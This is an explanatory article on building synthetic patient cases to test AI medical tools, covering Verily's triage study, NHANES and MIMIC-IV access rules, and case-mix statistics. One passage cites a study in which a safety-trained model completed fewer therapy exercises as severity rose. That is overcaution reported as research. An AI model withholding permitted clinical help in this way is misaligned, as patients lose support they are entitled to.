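# Synthetic patient data in evaluations of AI medical tools: case distributions, privacy and validity

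## What a synthetic patient case is and why medical AI is tested on it

A synthetic patient case is a description of a patient who does not correspond to any single real person. It may be written by a clinician or generated by a computer program. Researchers and companies use these cases to test AI medical tools, from chatbots that advise people about symptoms to programs that summarise hospital charts. Such tests fall between a written exam, which tests medical knowledge without any particular patient, and a clinical study, which tests a tool on real people. Using synthetic cases avoids the difficulty of obtaining real medical records, but the invented patients may not resemble the ones the tool will be used for, and a tool that does well on them may not do well in a clinic.

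The health technology company Verily ran a test of this kind on its Personal Health Assistant, a phone app. An adult describes symptoms in a chat, and the app recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment, or self-care at home. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), who all worked for Verily at the time, describe the test in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*.

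The team started from a published handbook of telephone-triage protocols, which nurses use to sort patients by how urgently they need care. They turned the protocols into templates for different symptoms and levels of urgency, then used a language model to help fill the templates with personas who differed in social background, medical history and course of symptoms. This gave 800 cases: 400 provisionally urgent, 300 non-urgent and 100 suitable for self-care. Each case had a written summary and a set of medical-history fields. The assistant received the fields at the start but never the summary. A second program, the patient simulator, used the summary to play the patient and disclosed details only when the assistant asked. An independent physician checked 200 of the cases beforehand for contradictions and for wording that gave the answer away, but the team later had to remove 26 duplicates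 or near-duplicates and two patients under 18, which left 772 cases.

Five physicians were assigned to each case and chose a level of care without seeing the assistant's answer. Their most common choice was treated as correct, and ties generally went to the more urgent level. The team set limits for three kinds of error in advance, and the assistant passed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each was below its limit.

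| Error | Cases | Rate (95% interval) | Limit | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case given a lower level of care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6–9.8) | 5% | No |
| Non-urgent case given self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2–23.2) | 15% | No |
| Non-urgent or self-care case given a higher level | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0–14.7) | 30% | Yes |

So the assistant failed in the direction that matters more for safety, but mostly on ambiguous cases. It missed three of the 312 urgent cases on which all reviewers agreed, and 25 of the other 94.

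Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Invented cases may lean towards textbook presentations. Every simulated patient had a medical visit from the past year on file, which many healthy young adults don't have. Real users forget things, change their story and use unexpected words more often than a simulator does. The standard of comparison was physicians' opinion of a written case, so the study cannot establish safety in use or accuracy against patients' actual outcomes.

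### The parts of a test case

Any such test needs four things. The patient information is whatever the tool can see or ask for, which in Verily's test is the history fields and the simulator's replies. The task is what the tool must do with that information, here recommend a level of care. The reference answer is the one counted as correct, here the physicians' most common choice. The scoring rule turns the comparison between the tool's answers and the reference answers into numbers, here three error rates, each with a limit.

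The same synthetic patients can be used in quite different tests, and the reference answer depends on the task as well as the patient. *Medmarks* (2026) includes LongHealth, a set of 20 synthetic patients, each with 5,090 to 6,754 words of documents, and 400 multiple-choice questions scored by simple accuracy. In one LongHealth task, the testers withhold all of the patient's documents, and the correct response is to decline to answer.

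The correct answer for a case also depends on who decides it. When Verily's team resolved ties between reviewers towards the less urgent level instead, the rate of missed urgent cases fell from 6.9% to 5.6%, although the assistant's recommendations were unchanged. Measured against individual reviewers, the rate ranged from 0% to 16%.

### Five things called synthetic

People use "synthetic" to describe at least five kinds of patient case. The list below orders them by how much of a real person's record ends up in the case, roughly from least to most.

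1. A hand-written vignette. A clinician composes a short description of a patient. Often no record enters at all, although Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, note that some authors work from real cases. Verily's 800 cases are close relatives, with a language model helping to draft from a nurses' handbook.
2. A case sampled from population statistics. A program draws an age, a sex and a set of conditions according to how common they are. Real people contribute only as part of totals.
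3. A record from a simulator. Synthea, a widely used example, applies rules about illness and care to an invented patient and outputs a medical record in a standard format, mostly as codes and without doctors' prose. Here too, real people enter through totals, in the statistics behind the rules.
4. A record from a model trained on real records. HALO, which Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, learns from many patients' histories and then produces new ones. Every record in the source data has some influence on the model, and an unusual one may leave a recognisable trace.
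5. A real note that a language model has rephrased. Nearly all the clinical content of one person's visit passes into the case.

Official definitions do not settle whether the rephrased note belongs on the list. Duke University's *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation* (2025) quotes the US Food and Drug Administration's description of synthetic data as "created artificially" and "partially or fully generated". The PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* describes them as artificially generated data that reflect the properties of real data. Both definitions depend on how the data were made and whether they resemble real data, and a rephrased note could meet either. Asking whether the case corresponds to a single real person gives a clearer answer.

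In Verily's earlier study, *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage*, Rashidian, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 519 encounters from the de-identified records of 1,000 patients and turned each into one vignette for the patient simulator. They call the results "synthetic test subjects", but each vignette describes one real person's symptoms and medicines. It is a reworded de-identified record, meaning a real person's record without the identifying details. Only the conversation is synthetic, since the simulator phrases the answers and fills gaps with plausible guesses. The 2026 study used the same simulator with invented vignettes, so its patients are synthetic too. Rashidian and colleagues had criticised fully synthetic patients because results on them may not generalise.

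Other projects fall in between. *TriageSim* (2026) takes the complaint, vital signs and urgency level from de-identified emergency records and adds an invented persona and dialogue. Seidel and colleagues also start with a real assessment, but adjust its answers towards those typical of a cluster of similar patients, usually 30 or more. The resulting case represents a group, so "synthetic" describes it more accurately. However, they kept clusters made up entirely of emergencies even when these were small, and an adjusted case from a very small cluster may still closely resemble a real patient's visit.

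### Why testers use invented patients

The most obvious reason to test medical AI on synthetic cases is that real patient records are hard to access. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, list privacy regulation, ethics review, data use agreements and the institution's own rules as barriers to using a hospital's records in an open test. Even de-identified collections, such as those on the research repository PhysioNet, often come with conditions. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) presents a suite of 37 medical benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), of which 16 are public, 7 require approval and 14 are private.

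Park and colleagues point out another problem with real charts, which is that what clinicians wrote down may differ from what was wrong with the patient. If a model names a diagnosis that the chart lacks, the tester cannot tell whether the model erred or the doctor left something out. Their benchmark avoids this by building 1,268 patients from exam-style questions. In one example, a program combined three questions about men aged 52 and 58 into a single 58-year-old with diabetes and three medical emergencies over sixteen months. The language model writes each record around diagnoses that are already set, so the testers know the correct answers.

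Synthetic cases also make it easier to test rare conditions, because an author can write the emergencies that the test requires. Seidel and colleagues had 3.2 million assessments from Germany's medical on-call service but decided against using a simple random sample as their test set, because it would return many near-identical common complaints and might miss rare emergencies.

A tester can also change one thing about an invented patient and keep everything else the same. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested models on cognitive behavioural therapy exercises in questioning distorted thoughts, and added 29 more severe versions. One model's task completion rate fell from 92% to 71%. Real patients with more severe conditions also differ in other ways, such as their history, so it would be much harder to attribute such a drop to severity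 alone.

Models' training text includes old exam questions and published case reports, so a model may recall an answer without working it out. *Applying Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2026) describes one remedy, a benchmark called Pretex-Eval that generates new questions from medical knowledge bases. MedHELM's private sets partly serve the same purpose. Each chart in *Synthetic Hospital* is new as a whole but preserves text from publicly available questions, which a model may recognise if they were in its training data.

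Few published evaluations of medical AI use real patient records. The usual figure is 5%, which both Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) and MedHELM repeat. It comes from a review of 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024, so it may be out of date. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, so the other 95% did not all use synthetic patients.

Newer counts from single specialties are higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (October 2025) found real patient data in 45 of 187 studies (24.1%), while another 48 gave too little detail to tell. The most recent count, *Applications of natural language processing and large language models in sports injury* (July 2026), found real text in 6 of 23 studies, but it counted news and social media posts as real text. These two counts cover different specialties and use different definitions,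 so they don't establish a rise from 5%. Some large tests do use real records, such as *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which uses 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain.

### Fidelity, validity and the mix of patients

Fidelity is how closely synthetic data reproduce the statistical patterns of real data. Validity is how far a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. The two are easily confused, and fidelity also depends on which patterns are compared. Suhas and colleagues compared real and synthetic dialogues from prolonged exposure, a therapy in which trauma patients revisit the memory. The two sets were almost equally readable (89.2 against 88.1 on a standard scale), but they differed significantly in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress, which a clinical supervisor would look at.

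A test set can also be unrealistic as a whole even when its individual cases are believable. Physicians who tried to tell the charts in *Synthetic Hospital* from real ones succeeded 53% of the time, little better than chance. But Park and colleagues aimed for plausible single records, and their mix of diseases follows exam material rather than any real population.

Whether that matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Verily deliberately made just over half of its cases urgent. This helps in estimating how often the assistant misses an urgent case, because 406 urgent cases give a far tighter estimate than the few that a realistic sample might contain. But it makes the cases useless for predicting how many users the app would send to an emergency department. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* also raises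 a more general concern that synthetic cases may overstate performance in routine care.

The case mix, meaning the shares of different kinds of patient in a test set, can change a score even when the tool's behaviour stays the same. Verily's 11.0% rate of excessive urgency combines 17 of 305 non-urgent cases (5.6%) and 23 of 59 self-care cases (39.0%). If the target population, the patients on whom the tool is meant to be used, had three self-care cases for every non-urgent one, the combined rate would be 0.25 × 5.6% + 0.75 × 39.0%, or about 31%. That is over the limit, which the assistant passed by a wide margin at 11.0%. The 39.0% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 59 cases.

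A set of synthetic cases can match a population on each characteristic separately and still get the combinations wrong. A marginal distribution describes how one characteristic is spread across a population, and a joint distribution describes how several characteristics occur together in the same people. In Verily's set, the marginal figures were 52.6% for urgent cases and 24.4% for cases involving neurological complaints such as headache or weakness. If urgency were unrelated to the type of complaint, 0.526 × 0.244 = 12.8% of the 772 cases, about 99, would be both urgent and neurological. The actual number was 142. A generator that copied the two marginal distributions and drew from each independently would produce about 43 too few urgent neurological cases and too many urgent cases with other complaints, while every table of single characteristics looked correct. Avoiding this requires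 source data that record all the relevant characteristics for the same people, such as data from participants in NHANES, the US national health and nutrition survey.

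## What NHANES and PhysioNet contain and what users may do with them

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) and PhysioNet offer detailed health data on real people, which testers can use to build synthetic cases. NHANES surveys people living at home across the United States, and anyone can download its public files. PhysioNet is a website that hosts hundreds of data collections. One of them, MIMIC-IV, holds the records of patients from a single Boston hospital and comes with a strict use agreement.

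### How NHANES selects and examines people

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has run NHANES as a continuous survey since 1999. The survey covers civilians who live outside institutions, so it leaves out nursing-home residents, prisoners and active-duty soldiers.

Participants have to travel to a mobile examination centre and will only do so if it is nearby, so a simple random sample of the country would not work. NCHS instead samples in four stages, which its *Supporting Statement B* (2025) sets out for the 2025–2026 survey. Staff choose census areas, then groups of blocks within those areas, then homes, and finally one or more people in each home. The plan was to examine about 5,000 people a year in 20 areas, whereas earlier cycles usually covered 15 areas a year.

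An NHANES interviewer first visits the participant's home and asks about health and living conditions. At the examination centre, a team that includes a nurse, laboratory staff and a dental hygienist takes measurements such as blood pressure, weight and hearing, and collects blood and urine. Two telephone interviews about diet follow. Because these data come from the same people, NHANES captures the joint distribution of characteristics such as income, diet, weight and cholesterol.

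NCHS also oversamples some groups, meaning it recruits more people from them than their share of the population, so that its estimates for those groups are precise enough. The groups change from cycle to cycle. According to *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey*, a page from the federal disease-prevention office (ODPHP), the groups oversampled from 2011 included Hispanic, Black and Asian people and, among white and other participants, poorer people and those aged 80 and over. Between August 2021 and August 2023, NCHS oversampled only people under 20 and people aged 60 and over. For 2025–2026 it planned to oversample children, people aged 65 and over, and Black people.

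The raw NHANES sample does not match the makeup of the US population. To correct for this, each participant has a survey weight, which is the number of people in the population they represent. NCHS starts from the inverse of the person's chance of selection, so someone with a 1 in 20,000 chance starts with a weight of 20,000. It then adjusts the weights for people who did not take part and scales them to match known population totals. NCHS (2026) warns that unweighted findings do not generalise to the US population. A generator that samples rows without their weights would reproduce the survey's recruitment targets instead of the population's case mix.

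Weights adjust for nonresponse only to the extent that people who refused resemble participants with similar recorded characteristics. In 2017–2018, 52% of eligible people gave an interview and 49% had an examination, compared with 86% and 78% in 1988–1994, according to CDC's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)*. Even with the larger number of areas planned for 2025–2026, NCHS expected that subgroups defined by sex, race and age together might be too small for reliable estimates, and a synthetic case usually specifies far more than three characteristics.

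### One public row, and what it leaves out

NHANES stores each person's data in several files, linked by a participant number. The invented example below joins fields from the demographic, examination and laboratory files. The US Department of Agriculture lists the same codes for sex, age and income in its guide to the 2021–2023 data.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and examination status (RIDSTATR) | 2 | Interviewed at home and examined |
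| Sex (RIAGENDR) | 2 | Female |
| Age in years (RIDAGEYR) | 80 | Aged 80 or over |
| Income ratio (INDFMPIR) | 1.4 | Family income is 1.4 times the poverty line |
| Systolic blood pressure | 142 mmHg | Measured at the examination centre |
| Total cholesterol | 188 mg/dL | Measured in a blood sample |
| Examination weight | 21,500 | People in the population whom she stands for |

In NHANES, NCHS records everyone aged 80 and over as 80. This is called top-coding, and it protects people whose age alone would make them stand out. A synthetic patient generator that treats 80 as an exact age will produce too many 80-year-olds and no one older.

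NCHS also removes other details that could identify participants. The public files omit state, county and postcode but include masked codes that let analysts account for the clustering of participants in a few areas. CDC stopped publishing age in months for most age groups in the 2015–2016 file because of growing concern about disclosure. Researchers can apply to use the withheld details under controlled conditions through the NCHS Research Data Center. NCHS also releases two years of data at a time, partly because a larger pool makes individuals harder to identify. Public users may analyse the data only for statistical purposes and must not try to identify anyone.

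The most recent public NHANES cycle covers August 2021 to August 2023. CDC's *NHANES August 2021–August 2023 Data Released with Obesity Report* (2024) describes a release of 61 files on topics including diabetes, diet, physical activity, balance, heavy metals and pesticides. The pandemic had cut short the previous cycle, and the new one used a different sample design. CDC's *Overview of Post–COVID-19 Pandemic Sample (NHANES August 2021–August 2023)* describes new weights for blood measurements. If synthetic data are generated from this cycle pooled with older ones, differences caused by the change in method may therefore look like changes in people's health.

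The survey then paused fieldwork to modernise. NCHS planned to release the 2025–2026 data only after both years of collection, so the newest records available in December 2026 describe people seen more than three years earlier. Axios' *HHS recalls laid-off health statistics staff* (2025) reported that all eight civilian staff in the survey's planning branch received layoff notices on a Friday in October 2025, and that the government withdrew them by the following Wednesday. Planning has continued since, and in June 2026 CDC was inviting comments on projects to test new designs and methods for the survey, according to the Rural Health Information Hub (2026).

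### PhysioNet's four levels of access

PhysioNet began in 1999 as an archive of physiological signals such as heart tracings. The MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology manages it, and it now also hosts hospital records, clinical text, images, software and trained models. Readers can therefore learn very little about which patients a test set came from if it is described only as "PhysioNet data", which could mean heart rhythms, sleep studies, voice recordings reduced to numerical features, or intensive-care charts.

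Most of the collections are open to everyone. For the rest, PhysioNet sets conditions that depend on how sensitive the data are.

| Access level | Who can download | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Software and data with minimal privacy risk |
| Restricted | Registered users who sign a data use agreement | More sensitive data that do not call for individual vetting |
| Credentialed | Users whom PhysioNet has vetted and who sign the agreement | Sensitive de-identified clinical data |
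| Contributor review | Credentialed users whose project plan the data's contributor has approved | Data available only for specified research uses |

To become credentialed, a researcher submits personal and professional details and names a reference, and PhysioNet staff check that the person has a legitimate interest in the data. Collections such as MIMIC-IV also require a course in research ethics and privacy. Approval typically takes one to two weeks, according to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, but in June 2026 PhysioNet warned of significant delays because of staffing changes. In July 2025, PhysioNet blocked users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela from certain collections to comply with US data-security rules, according to its *Latest News* (2026).

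### What MIMIC-IV covers

MIMIC-IV is a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1, which covers 364,627 patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. MIMIC stands for "Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care", but only 65,366 of the patients (18%) had an intensive-care stay. Another 141,175 (39%) visited the emergency department and never stayed in the hospital.

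The hospital tables contain laboratory results, cultures, prescriptions, drug administration and billing codes for diagnoses and procedures. The intensive-care tables add fluids given, urine output and values staff charted at the bedside. Johnson and colleagues deliberately did not clean the data, so users will find implausible values. They removed newborns and keep a further 15,748 patients out of the public release as an internal test set.

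The MIMIC-IV team de-identified the records by removing the identifiers listed in the US health privacy law HIPAA and replacing patient and admission numbers with random ones. They also shifted all of each patient's dates by a single random amount, into the years 2100–2200. Two blood tests taken four hours apart are still four hours apart in the database. But two patients admitted in "2130" may have come in years apart, and the real year is available only as a three-year band. A generator can therefore learn how fast a patient's condition changed, but not which patients were in the hospital at the same time. Patients over 89 are all recorded as 91, so a developer who combines MIMIC-IV with NHANES has to handle two different codes for old age.

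Doctors' notes are in a companion collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note*. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) provide 331,794 discharge summaries, which recount a hospital stay from admission to discharge, and about 2.3 million radiology reports. They ran hand-written rules and a neural network over the text and replaced with three underscores anything that either one flagged as identifying. In earlier work the method had caught 99.9% of identifying details in radiology reports, and a manual review of discharge summaries found none left. The collection dates from January 2023, before the main database gained its 2020–2022 stays, so tests that need full notes draw on older care.

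### What users may share, derive and send to a language model

Credentialed PhysioNet users accept a licence that limits the data to "lawful use in scientific research" and bars any attempt to identify patients. The licence also states that "The LICENSEE will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else," so even members of the same research team or university class must each obtain access separately. A company that wants to test a product on these records must be able to show that the test is scientific research.

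Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), "any derived datasets or models should be treated as containing sensitive information," and anyone who wants to share them should do so on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source data. Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert (2024) did this with *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*, a language-model test built from the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal disease. Only credentialed users can access the cases.

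Synthetic patient data is not automatically exempt from access restrictions. In *Synthetic Acute Hypotension and Sepsis Datasets Based on MIMIC-III*, Kuo, Finfer and colleagues (2022) trained a generator on an earlier version of the database and produced 3,910 synthetic patients with dangerously low blood pressure and 2,164 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Although they wanted people to be able to distribute the data freely, and estimated the risk of matching a synthetic sepsis patient to a real individual at 0.045%, they released both sets under the credentialed licence.

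PhysioNet has not applied the rule uniformly. *MIMIC-III-Ext-Synthetic-Clinical-Trial-Questions* (Woo, Burkhart and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions about patient records. It is available at the restricted level, which requires a signed agreement but no individual vetting. Only the questions and answers are synthetic, written by a language model, and the file also includes the text of the real, de-identified clinical records. It is still easier to obtain than Kuo and colleagues' artificial patients.

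Researchers may not print an individual MIMIC note or image in a paper without the patient's explicit consent. PhysioNet recommends creating synthetic data for examples instead, but does not specify how. If a language model produced an example by rewording a real note, the result would be a derived text and carry the obligations that apply to such texts, unlike an example that a clinician writes from general knowledge.

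Testers of commercial chatbots normally send each case over the internet to the company that runs the model, so the most important rule for them concerns outside services. According to PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), the use agreement "explicitly prohibits sharing access to the data with third parties", including through a programming interface. Under the same notice, researchers who use cloud services anyway must make sure that the service retains nothing, does not train on the data and lets no employee read them. If they can't fully verify this, they should not use the service. PhysioNet strongly recommends running a model on local machines.

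The two halves of the notice are hard to reconcile, and the responsibility falls on the researcher. An earlier version, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), suggested a specific Microsoft service with human review turned off. The current notice endorses no platform and warns that even services advertising zero retention may log or cache data. A team can easily test a downloadable model on MIMIC-IV, but testing a model available only through its maker's servers requires assurances that the maker may not give.

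### How the two sources differ

| | NHANES | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Population | US civilians living outside institutions | Emergency and intensive-care patients of one Boston hospital |
| Setting | Home interview and mobile examination centre | Routine hospital care |
| Period of newest data | August 2021–August 2023 | 2020–2022 |
| Main strengths | Diet, income, habits, body measurements and standard laboratory tests | Course of acute illness, treatments, discharge summaries and radiology reports |
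| Main gaps | No clinical notes, little acute illness | Few healthy people, little ordinary primary care |
| Weights to represent the US | Yes | No |
| Access | Public download | Credentialed |

Neither NHANES nor MIMIC-IV is a good match for the users of an app like Verily's symptom assistant, who are at home and have just noticed something wrong. NHANES covers people at home, but someone with crushing chest pain would not go to a scheduled survey examination. MIMIC-IV has many patients with chest pain, but only those who went to the hospital. It leaves out people who called a family doctor or waited for the pain to pass, for whom advice to stay at home might have been right.

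The two sources also differ in why measurements are taken. NHANES staff follow a protocol and test participants whether or not the participants feel ill. In a hospital, a clinician usually orders a test because something about the patient suggests it. For example, blood lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and patients who have a lactate result are likely to be sicker than those who don't, so the average result is a poor guide to hospital patients in general. Kuo and colleagues therefore included seven columns in their low-blood-pressure data that record only whether staff took a given measurement in a given hour. They describe this information as usually highly informative, and a generator that fills in a lactate value for every patient loses it.

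### A patient from neither population

It is tempting to combine the two sources, taking the ordinary life from one and the acute illness from the other. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an AI tool recognises sepsis in a realistic range of American adults. She draws a profile from NHANES: a 58-year-old woman with diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 134 and a creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL, which indicates healthy kidneys. NHANES has no intensive-care measurements, so she finds a 58-year-old woman with diabetes in MIMIC-IV and attaches that patient's results: lactate 4.6 mmol/L, arterial pH 7.21 and creatinine 2.9 mg/dL. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

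The case now has two creatinine values, and a clinician could read the rise from 0.8 to 2.9 as sudden kidney failure caused by sepsis. But the Boston patient may have had kidney disease for years, with 2.9 as her normal level. Combining the records has created a medical event that happened to neither woman, and a reference answer taken from the Boston record will not include it.

The developer could fix this case by hand, but the same problem affects the whole test set. Let X stand for the characteristics she matched on (age, sex and diabetes), Y for everything else in the NHANES profile, and Z for the intensive-care results. Real intensive-care patients follow a joint distribution, which can be written as

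p(X, Y, Z | intensive care) = p(X, Y | intensive care) × p(Z | X, Y, intensive care).

Her procedure draws from something else:

p(X, Y | living at home) × p(Z | X, intensive care).

The first factor describes the wrong people, since those who reach intensive care differ from those at home. The second factor no longer includes Y, which amounts to assuming that the intensive-care results are unrelated to the rest of the profile among people of the same age, sex and diabetes status.

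Suppose half of the diabetic patients in intensive care have chronic kidney disease, and potassium is dangerously high in 40% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it. Overall, 25% of these patients have high potassium. Among diabetic people at home, only 20% have chronic kidney disease. If the developer builds 100 cases from home profiles and attaches intensive-care results at random, the 80 patients without kidney disease will include about 20 with high potassium, instead of the 8 expected at the true rate of 10%. The 20 patients with kidney disease will include about 5 with high potassium, instead of 8. A tool that has correctly learned to associate kidney disease with high potassium would then be tested on cases in which the two are unrelated.

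Both sources contain information about kidney disease, so matching on it as well would fix this error. NHANES records diet and detailed income, but MIMIC-IV does not. Matching cannot show how these relate to lactate in septic patients, because neither source records them alongside lactate for the same people.

The NHANES participant's survey weight is also invalid once the laboratory results are added. If she represents 30,000 women living at home, keeping that survey weight would imply that 30,000 such women have sepsis.

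The developer's best option depends on the target population. For an intensive care tool, she can take the whole profile from MIMIC-IV and accept that it reflects one hospital. For a tool used at home, she can keep the NHANES profile and have a clinician write an illness that fits it, without claiming that the illness is as common in the test set as in life. She could still use the combined patient to check whether the tool reacts to a lactate of 4.6, provided that a clinician has reviewed the case and set the reference answer, but she could not use it to estimate how often the tool would be right.

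Combining the sources also restricts what she may do with the result. She could share the NHANES profile freely, but the case now includes a Boston patient's measurements, so PhysioNet's rules for derived data apply. She can no longer post the test set on a public website, and before sending it to a commercial chatbot she has to check how the company handles the data.

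## Building a mix of cases that reflects a population

After choosing a data source, a developer can build a representative test set in five steps. She names the target population, chooses the characteristics that the cases should reproduce, estimates how common each combination is, draws the patients, and compares the result with the population.

### Naming the population and choosing the characteristics

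A target population needs a place, a date and a rule about who belongs to it. Song and Hong (2026) show how much the rule matters in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*. They compared the mix of sex, age group and province in Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million invented Korean adults that NVIDIA released in April 2026, with official counts. Korea's resident register includes citizens living abroad and leaves out foreign residents, while the census counts people who live in the country. A group's share of the same invented adults could be wrong by up to 1.81 percentage points when measured against the April 2026 register, but by no more than 0.56 points against the 2024 census figures for Korean nationals.

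The rule for a medical tool also has to cover how people come to use the tool. No national survey lists the users of a symptom app, so a developer who uses the general adult population instead is guessing who the app's users will be.

The characteristics worth including are those that affect how well the tool works, such as age, existing illnesses and medicines. Sex, age and region are the easiest to match because censuses record them, but they may not be enough. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by these three barely reduced systematic bias. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of combinations. Two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces make 204 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 cases would average about five for each.

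The share of patients with a condition also depends on how the condition is defined. CDC's *Weighting*, a guide to NHANES for analysts, defines hypertension as a systolic pressure of at least 140, a diastolic pressure of at least 90, or current use of medication to lower blood pressure. By that definition, 32.1% of adults had hypertension in 2015–2016. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same thresholds to the 2021–2023 data but leaves out medication, and reports 17.9%. The surveys are several years apart, but most of the gap probably comes from people whose medication keeps their pressure below the thresholds. A tool that checks for drug interactions needs those people in its test set.

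### Estimating weighted shares

The share of a group in the population is the total survey weight of its members divided by the total survey weight of everyone:

share of group g = (sum of wᵢ over participants in g) ÷ (sum of wᵢ over all participants),

where wᵢ is the survey weight of participant i. Oh and colleagues calculated shares with and without the weights for adults in the newest NHANES cycle.

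| Group | Share of participants | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 25.7% | 35.4% |
| Aged 60–79 | 40.1% | 26.5% |
| Told by a doctor that they have diabetes | 14.9% | 12.1% |
| Hypertension (measured pressure only) | 20.6% | 17.9% |

A generator that ignored the weights would produce 149 patients with diabetes in every 1,000 instead of 121. The error can be larger within a subgroup. Among Hispanic adults in 2015–2016, CDC gives a hypertension rate of 33.4% unweighted and 23.1% weighted. The gap is partly due to the survey recruiting so many Hispanic people aged 60 and over.

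NHANES files contain several survey weights, and CDC's rule is to use the weight for the characteristic measured on the fewest people. In 2013–2016, 11,488 adults aged 20 and over completed an interview, 11,062 of them also had an examination, and 4,660 gave a fasting blood sample. A developer who wants fasting triglycerides in every profile can therefore use fewer than half of the participants.

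The weighted shares are estimates. Oh and colleagues give the diabetes figure a standard error of 0.71 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10.7% to 13.5%. A test set with 115 diabetic patients per 1,000 is therefore as defensible as one with 121.

### Three ways to draw the patients

Suppose that 12% of adults have diabetes, 14% have kidney disease and 4% have both. (These numbers are invented.) A developer wants 1,000 cases.

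She could draw each characteristic independently, which requires only published totals. The chance that a case has both diseases is then 0.12 × 0.14 = 1.68%, so the set will contain about 17 such patients instead of 40. The numbers with diabetes (120) and with kidney disease (140) will still look right. If the tool advises on medicines, the 23 missing patients are among those it is most likely to advise wrongly, because failing kidneys clear some diabetes drugs more slowly.

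She could instead draw whole profiles from the survey, giving each participant a chance of selection equal to their survey weight divided by the total. About 40 of the 1,000 cases will then have both diseases. This also preserves every other relationship among the recorded characteristics, including those she never considered. An online statistics chapter, also titled *Weighting*, shows some real rows from 2015–2016. A 62-year-old in the file represents about 134,700 people and a 53-year-old about 24,300, so the older participant should appear in the test set 5.5 times as often.

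Heavy weights therefore produce repeated profiles. Even if about 6,000 adults had equal weights, 1,000 draws with replacement would pick only about 920 different people, and unequal weights reduce the number further. Rare combinations of characteristics that the survey missed will never appear. Each profile also copies a real participant's row, so it is a de-identified record rather than a synthetic one, even if someone adds an invented complaint.

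The remaining option is to fit a model of the joint distribution and draw new patients from it. In the example, a third of the people with diabetes have kidney disease (4 out of 12), compared with 11.4% of those without diabetes (10 out of 88). The program first draws whether a patient has diabetes, then draws kidney disease at the rate for that group. On average, 40 of the 120 diabetic patients and 100 of the other 880 get kidney disease, so both the totals and the overlap match the proportions in the example. With more characteristics, the program draws each one at a rate that depends on those already drawn.

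| Method | What it preserves | What it takes from real rows | Cases with both diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Each characteristic separately | Totals only | 17 |
| Whole profiles by survey weight | All relationships among recorded characteristics | A complete row per case | About 40 |
| Fitted joint model | The relationships built into the model | Estimated rates, which may give away a row if a combination is very rare | About 40 |

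A fitted model can misrepresent a population if its makers leave out relationships between characteristics. NVIDIA used such a model to create its invented Koreans, and according to its documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the result with official Korean data. The split between men and women was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but women's share of male-dominated occupations was two to three times the official figure. The exact size of that error depends on how Bae sorted job titles into official classes. The share of invented graduates working as plant and machine operators differed by only 1.0 percentage point between engineering and the humanities, compared with 14.8 points among real graduates.

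In medicine, a model might make this error by linking each disease to age and sex but not to the other diseases. It would then produce too few patients with several related conditions.

### Checking and correcting the draw

Song and Hong measure the gap between two mixes with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in test set − share in population|, added up over all combinations.

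In the invented example, the true shares are 4% with both diseases, 8% with diabetes only, 10% with kidney disease only and 78% with neither. Drawing the two diseases independently gives 1.68%, 10.32%, 12.32% and 75.68%. Each share is off by 2.32 points, so the distance is 4.64 points. This is the largest possible error in the share of any group formed from these combinations. The error is that large for people with exactly one of the diseases, who make up 18% of the population but 22.64% of the cases.

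Some distance arises by chance. Song and Hong estimated how much by repeatedly drawing a million records from the official distribution. With 1,000 cases and the four combinations above, a correct procedure would miss by about 1.5 points on average, so the distance of 4.64 points reflects a real fault. With 1,000 cases and 204 combinations of equal size, chance would produce a distance of about 18 points. The developer can therefore check a small test set only on a few broad groups. The developer can also avoid most of the chance error by fixing the number of patients in each combination in advance, for example by including exactly 40 who have both diseases.

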